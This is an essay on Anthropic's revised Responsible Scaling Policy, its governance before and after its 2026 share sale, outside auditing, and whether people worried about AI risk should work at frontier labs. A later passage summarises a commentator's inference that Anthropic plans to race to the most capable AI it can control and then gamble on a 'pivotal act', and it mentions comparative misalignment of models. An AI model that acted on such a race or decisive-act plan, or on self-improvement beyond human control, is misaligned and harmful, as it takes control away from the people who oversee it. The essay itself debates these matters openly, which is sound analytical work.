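But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges its own safeguards, and the tests often give no clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that must pause when it crosses a threshold also has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s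 RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself gave this as an argument for changing its policy.

The biggest weakness of a company's safety commitments is that the company can rewrite them. California and New York now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can weaken its framework and then follow the weaker version. The main penalty for dropping a commitment is therefore damage to the company's reputation, which depends on other people treating the change as a broken promise.

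### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew the safety procedures for their AI Safety Level (ASL), its term for each set of safeguards. The policy allowed an exception for competition only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

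Version 2 contained a much wider exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, so someone who read only the main text could easily have missed it. Williams and Freund point out that it made all the commitments conditional in principle.

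Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It remains committed to its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it turned some of the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

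In return, Anthropic promised more information. It is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explaining why it decided to go ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when a model is both "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the subject of a report that Anthropic has significantly redacted. Anthropic said it meant to get outside reviews well before they became compulsory, and had started on one for its first report.

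Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compared to grading its own homework.

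### Had Anthropic's staff called the policy binding?

Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. He had been asking them about the older dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. He says they replied that, whatever anyone had vaguely said about that, the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

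He also pointed to a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3 came out, Hubinger said that his claim had been about what the conditions were, and that he had never said Anthropic would not change them. Habryka replied that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and that the policy did not mention it.

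Hubinger's reading of his own words is defensible, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that the exchange was a bad example. But his words were a strange answer to someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop. The private conversations are stronger evidence for Habryka's case, although readers have only his account of them.

Thomas partly supported that account. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". But he believes the company has followed whichever version of its policy was in force, and he thinks version 3 is an improvement. He also disclosed that many staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, more than a year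 before its release. That discussion did not mean the company had decided to change the policy, but people outside were relying on the old text during that year, and a candid company would have told them it might change.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3. He had helped invent such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and one reader complained that hardly anyone in the discussion mentioned the financial interest this gives him. Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, give regulators something tested to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks the first goal was partly met, because without the policies Anthropic would not have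 made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic had chosen the later commitments badly. Its leaders thought models might cross the next thresholds within about two years, and people understood the policy to require security against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky believed the company could meet that requirement only by pausing, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued and governments did nothing. So staff were spending effort on a standard they could not meet instead of on safeguards they could build.

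Karnofsky's own record is fairly consistent. Habryka exempted him from the charge of overselling the policy, and his early writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses. But his argument shows that the 2023 promise was unwise, not that Anthropic never made it. He says he wishes the original RSP had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He also says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour Anthropic pausing alone, but the document is private, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

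### The price of a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, published on 1 April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to say so openly and in advance. He still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on, which had made later cooperation harder between companies and with governments. From now on, he wrote, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and he asked Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "commitment".

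Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should have abandoned it, but he still wanted the company held accountable. These positions are consistent, because if reputation is the main thing enforcing a commitment, forgiving every reversal that seems sensible at the time removes that enforcement. Leaders can nearly always find a sensible reason to abandon a promise once it becomes burdensome. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, offered one when he said that the company had expected a better climate for policy and coordination by 2026.

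This penalty falls only on companies that make promises. A reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed to see people in the AI safety community criticise Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they criticised OpenAI for caring less about safety. If they do this, other companies have a reason to promise little. It would be fairer to stop giving Anthropic credit for its pledges and to judge it, like its competitors, by its present safeguards and conduct. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, had a particular reason to stop giving credit for pledges. Anthropic staff had first told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier, and later because it had the RSP.

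### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders?

A board can respond to events that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the board independent. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special share that lets them elect directors, and eventually a majority of the board.

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for his project AI Lab Watch, doubted that this power was real. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called this a "failsafe" and explained that the required majority would grow over time. But Anthropic had not published the percentages, and Stein-Perlman worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon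 and Google, might be able to meet them. Even if they never tried, the threat could keep the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. He suspected that Anthropic was withholding the details because they would look bad. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, reported that the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026.

Anthropic disclosed much more later that month, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes a structure that gives ordinary investors very little power. The Trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The company's strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly hold non-voting stock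 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

So the danger Stein-Perlman described, of outside investors bending the Trust to their wishes, now looks smaller, and the founders are the people most able to resist the Trust. The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can fill the other three. But one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. If the Trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual stock-exchange rules, which KSL's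 *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. With the employees' support, the founders' side could therefore keep a friendly director in the fourth seat against the Trust's wishes and have a majority.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This may be a sensible precaution against bad trustees. It also resembles what happened at OpenAI, where the staff decided the outcome without a formal vote. Anthropic's trustees would have to win over the employees, many of whom own stock, to get their way on that seat.

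The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they supervise the company mainly through the directors they choose. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One trustee seat was vacant, as was one of the board seats the Trust fills. Under the charter in force before the sale, the board vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaking any tie.

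Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission. On paper, the Trust can do so by replacing directors, provided it acts before the founders and staff unite against it. As far as is publicly known, it has never had to replace directors for this reason.

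### What has Anthropic given up?

Promises are easy to make, so actions that put a company's business at risk are better evidence of what its leaders will do. In early 2026, around the time it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and defence contractors. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

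When a powerful customer threatened them, Anthropic's leaders held to a limit they had already set, though they could not have known that a court would side with them. Even Mowshowitz gave them credit for it in the post that attacked the new RSP. He wrote that he had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later. But the limit concerned what a customer could do with Anthropic's models, so holding to it is weaker evidence about whether the company would hold back a model it thought too dangerous.

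In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record more broadly in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin had listed the weakened RSP, huge deals for computing power, and a draft bill that would have overridden much state regulation. In reply, Amodei cited Anthropic's support for California's safety law, its strict filters on biology, a delayed model release, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He admitted some mistakes, including in how Anthropic had handled the bill, but said its sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases.

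Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced measures closer to what the old RSP had promised. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" he wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

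This went further than Mowshowitz had expected. A month earlier he had read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. In April he had also pledged to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at important cost to itself. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, although Amodei did say "at least". The cost is hard to judge from outside, and the halt to releases may cost more than the training delay. If both last well into 2027, Mowshowitz should probably concede that he was wrong.

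In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity, because a delay can be a large sacrifice for a company and still hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI. If anything, the estimate supports Karnofsky's view that one company pausing alone achieves little directly. The benefit of such a pause would have to come from better safeguards or from other companies doing the same.

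The delay doesn't restore the old commitment either, because Anthropic's leaders chose when it began and will decide when the safeguards are good enough to end it. The delay is a reason to think better of their judgment, on which more now depends.

### Can outsiders check?

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and examine its models and safety practices, could make some of this trust in its leaders unnecessary. They would not have to rely on what the chief executive chose to mention, as Toner said OpenAI's directors had to. Outside review has already produced some useful disagreement. Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reporting while agreeing that the risk was low.

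Reuters reported in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards they will be checked against are settled.

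An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether its security works as described. People would then have to trust the auditor on those questions instead of Amodei or Altman, which is an improvement only if the auditor can see what it asks for, publish what it finds and afford to lose the client. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that no well-established organisations yet exist for broad outside review, and suggest that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them.

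Auditors would find it harder to say whether a model is safe. When version 3 of the RSP came out, Chris Painter of METR said that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. An honest auditor might therefore report that nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Unless a government steps in, the company's leaders and the board they largely control would still decide whether to release it.

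## Should people worried about AI risk work for these companies or speak in their favour?

Someone with a job offer from OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide how far to rely on the company's leaders before any auditor has reported. Many people in the AI safety community have faced that choice, because both companies recruit from it. The community's best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find jobs that do a lot of good. In 2024, its answer to whether people should take jobs at these companies was "it's complicated".

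### What the case for joining depends on

People who favour joining argue that a worried employee can influence a company from inside. She can study the most capable models before outsiders see them, with far more computing power than she would have elsewhere. And if she turns the job down, it will probably go to someone who cares less about safety.

An employee who hopes to make an AI company safer depends on its leaders to act on bad news. She may persuade her colleagues, but the leaders decide whether to delay a model. Early access lets her find a dangerous flaw sooner, but that helps little if the company releases the model anyway. If she is more careful than the person who would replace her, she will raise more alarms, but somebody senior still has to respond to them.

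The value of safety research at these companies can depend heavily on whether their leaders act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher's finding would do 10 units of good if the leaders acted on it, and that her work also does 2 units of harm by speeding the company up.

- If the leaders have a 50 per cent chance of acting, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so she does good on balance.
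- If they have a 10 per cent chance of acting, it is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so she does harm.

She breaks even if there is a 20 per cent chance that leaders act on her warning. An engineer in a capabilities role might do 6 units of harm by speeding the company up, and would need a 60 per cent chance to break even with an equally valuable warning.

Nobody can measure the real quantities, but OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, which gave safety researchers there a reason to estimate a low percentage. The calculation also leaves out findings a researcher can publish, which governments and other companies may use even if her own company's leaders don't.

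The point about replacements applies to both the harm and the good. If someone else would have sped the company up just as much, she adds none of those 2 units of harm. If that person would also have made the finding, she adds none of the 10 units of good. 80,000 Hours gives the point little weight, because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better could mean doing more harm.

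### Safety roles and capabilities roles

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks are among the best available, even at a company that is making things worse overall. It thinks most other jobs, including those in sales and operations, mainly help the company grow and bring powerful AI sooner. It generally advises against such work but allows exceptions, including one for an unusually responsible company whose progress might keep less cautious projects out. Anyone who relies on that exception has to judge the company's leaders as well as the job. 80,000 Hours updated this advice in 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more worried about the companies.

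Remmelt Ellen, a persistent critic of the labs, rejects the safety roles too. Ellen (2024) gave four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Safety researchers can't keep up with models that other engineers are making ever larger and more connected. Their methods help turn models into products. Managers under competitive pressure can reassign them to work they never agreed to do. And their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians.

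If Ellen's first reason is right, the finding is worth almost nothing even when leaders act on it. But that reason would also count against the same research at a university, and Ellen gives little argument for it. If the second and fourth are right, the harm is greater, and in the fourth case this is true even when leaders ignore everything the researcher finds. The point about competitive pressure has the most support from later events at both companies, although Ellen's own example was a third-hand report, which he said he could not confirm, that Google managers had made DeepMind's safety researchers work on a product.

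Before it updated its advice, 80,000 Hours replied that it disagreed, and that working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles". Ellen answered that many people used its job board without reading the advice, so they could click through to an application without seeing a warning. He had reported several listings, and 80,000 Hours had removed one because the job seemed more focused on capabilities than before. He also suggested putting a link to the cautions beside each lab's jobs, which seems hard to object to, since 80,000 Hours itself told people to take "an enormous amount of care". In September 2025 he still complained, in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, that 80,000 Hours recommended Anthropic to talented engineers.

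A commenter under the 2024 post defended even capabilities roles. He argued that members of an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so it matters how many of them are frightened. An engineer who builds the models may also see things that the company keeps from its safety team, and colleagues find it easier to dismiss a warning from someone whose job is to worry. This is a reasonable account of how persuasion works in an office, but it omits how much a good engineer speeds up the company, which was most of the harm in the invented example.

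Joe Rogero answered the question in June 2025 with a flat "No". But five months later, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was leaving one of the community's main funders for Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He made the move even though he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

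The calculation fits his job less well than a safety researcher's. He helps write the instructions, so he doesn't have to find a danger and then hope that someone responds. But he still needs the leaders to keep those instructions when they become commercially inconvenient.

### Endorsement and the memory of FTX

People who never work for a lab can still help it by vouching for its leaders. In "A tale of two Sams" (2024), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller compared Sam Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor and invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after he misused its customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

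FTX matters to this community because its members had praised Bankman-Fried, taken his money and helped his reputation. Time reported in 2023 that several people had warned leaders of the movement about him years before the collapse. So the community has already been badly wrong about a leader who said he shared its goals, and private warnings did not reach most of the people relying on him. The FTX case is poor evidence about Altman, whom nobody has shown to have stolen anything, but it is better evidence of how easily the community can misplace its trust.

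The reply to Miller is that people can deal with a leader without trusting him fully. Governments negotiate with rivals they distrust, and an employee can take a job at OpenAI while getting every important promise in writing. This is a good answer about dealing with Altman, but it doesn't cover telling others that he is safe to rely on. Someone who makes a deal with him mostly bears the risk of misjudging him, but vouching for him passes that risk on to others, who may know much less.

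Job listings fall somewhere between the two. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. By then the board listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs. Readers may still take a listing as an endorsement. Someone had asked under Ellen's post whether 80,000 Hours, which people associate with doing good, passes some of its reputation on to any company it lists.

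Amodei also treats the choice of employer as a public signal. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he wants people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. If this works on Anthropic's rivals, it should also work on Anthropic when people turn down its offers and explain why.

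### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing capabilities work, on pretraining, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He asked researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

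*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had drawn 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. This partly supports the commenter who thought people would listen more to a worried engineer than to a safety researcher, though the public was probably also more receptive in 2026. Coxon reached this audience by leaving, so the episode does little to support the argument that people should join and speak up from inside.

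People who stayed at Anthropic mostly agreed with Coxon. Colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", and paddo quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An applicant therefore can't assume that people inside the company are keeping a solution secret.

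Amodei's response became less clear under questioning. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), described a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei moved on to Coxon, and said that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately. Amodei might have meant that Coxon was mainly criticising the race, which is partly true, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the words "neither company".

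Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR about two weeks before Coxon's thread. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition more than any one company. He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He thought even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that companies agreeing to do this would risk breaking antitrust law. He also doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. His move suggests he thought he could do more about this at METR, even though he would lose some access to the models.

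Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November (Zarkesh, 2026). He wrote that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world" and credited the company with real sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Yet he found it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world.

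In his view, Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself. It also helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. He was more concerned that Anthropic's hostility towards its competitors and China had got in the way of cooperation. If its staff believe that only Anthropic can be trusted to lead, almost any decision that keeps it ahead looks altruistic. They then have a reason to keep thinking badly of Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would weaken the case for their own work.

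If Zarkesh is right, more honest leaders would not solve the problem. Amodei could always tell the truth and still do harm because he misjudges his rivals. Leaders could also be unlikely to act on bad news without being liars, because they may believe the warning but conclude that falling behind would be worse.

When OpenAI published its perplexity losses, which measure how well its models predict text, Zarkesh called it an olive branch to the other labs. He worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any shared way of slowing down. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He offered to collaborate but argued that labs could easily game the measure. Kaplan may be right, and the next few months should show whether Anthropic will accept some other measure,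 which would partly test Zarkesh's fear.

### Should worried employees quit?

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, who had defended the sincerity of Amodei's early warnings, gave the name SURA to a view he summarised as "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of the view, which includes the claim that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if their company is better than its competitors.

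Alexander opposes having everyone who understands alignment resign from these companies to raise the alarm. He would most like a global pause, but thinks it probably won't happen. Humanity would then depend on the companies that build the most powerful AI, and he wants people who understand alignment to be working there.

Mowshowitz agreed that people should prepare for the pause to fail, but he thought that resignations with a public warning plainly work, and that reasonable versions of SURA probably help even with Alexander's fallback. Lawmakers called for regulation after Coxon's thread, which is evidence that such resignations work, but it doesn't show what Anthropic lost when Coxon left. A pretraining researcher's departure should also worry Alexander less than a safety researcher's, since it reduces the company's speed more than its caution.

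Geoffrey Irving, who has done safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) prefers a version in which a company stops capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and may start again if nobody follows. That would let worried people stay without making models more powerful. But the company's leaders decide whether to do this, and an employee can only ask for a pause or try to move to another team.

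Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He argued that it amounts to the same plan as the cruder view that America should race to dominate AI, because in both, people who think they are the good guys build the dangerous thing first. Alexander replied that he prefers a pause that includes governments, and failing that, one among the companies that take alignment seriously (quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace, 2026). That is a fair correction about his preferences, but an employee who helps a company race still has to consider whether racing makes either pause less likely, as Zarkesh came to believe it does.

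*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), examines what such an employee would be helping with. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. Anthropic would then let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from other AI projects. Anthropic has not announced such a plan.

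CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but defends it seriously, arguing that hardly anyone else has laid out a full plan for reaching safety and that the strategy might even be the best one if the danger of misaligned AI turns out to be negligible. CA23 also says that Claude is less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's models, that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. These last three points are reasons to work for Anthropic rather than OpenAI, but they don't by themselves show that joining Anthropic is better than working outside the labs.

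The first objection is about Anthropic's lead. CA23 expects the company to have less than a month of lead it could give up when the time comes, which is shorter than the pretraining delay that Amodei announced a day after the post. If so, its leaders would have a few weeks to act on safety researchers' findings without losing first place. After that, how likely they are to act depends on whether they would accept second place, and Zarkesh thought the bar for any decision that risked losing first place was very high. CA23 ends with recommendations for both Anthropic and its employees.

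### Money, friends and missing information

Critics suspect that people inside the companies are too comfortable to see the problem. Anthropic's sale of shares in November made hundreds of people millionaires, according to Fore. 80,000 Hours had warned that pay at the labs stops some people from leaving as soon as they think they should. Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested, as Antonin notes, so money is a poor explanation for what he said. That makes his account of what colleagues told him more credible, but it doesn't make his forecasts more reliable.

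Pledging equity to charity only partly removes the financial conflict of interest. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. Someone who has pledged shares still wants their price to rise, perhaps with a clearer conscience, because more money would then go to good causes.

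Friendship affects the critics too. When protesters gathered at Anthropic's share sale to demand a ban on AI that builds better AI, one sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, thought the signs were worded as if to scold an ally, and that the event would look like a family squabble to a reporter. One protester had admitted, "we actually like these people." Liking them may be reasonable, but it makes the community's good opinion of Anthropic less independent than it looks.

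People who work at the companies reply that outsiders don't know enough to judge. They are partly right, and the companies are partly to blame for what outsiders don't know. Vendrov left out events because he thought describing them would breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and he says he has very little idea what happens at Anthropic now. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If that is true, outsiders who rely on public statements will tend to underestimate how worried the companies' leaders are.

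Employees also lack information, mostly about people outside their company. Zarkesh spent the months after he left Anthropic talking to staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and was surprised by how much his view of the company changed. While he worked there, he had not seen how motivated his own reasoning was. His new contacts could also have biased him, since many of them compete with Anthropic or criticise it professionally. But unlike most people in this debate, he had heard Anthropic's side for nearly two years before he heard theirs.
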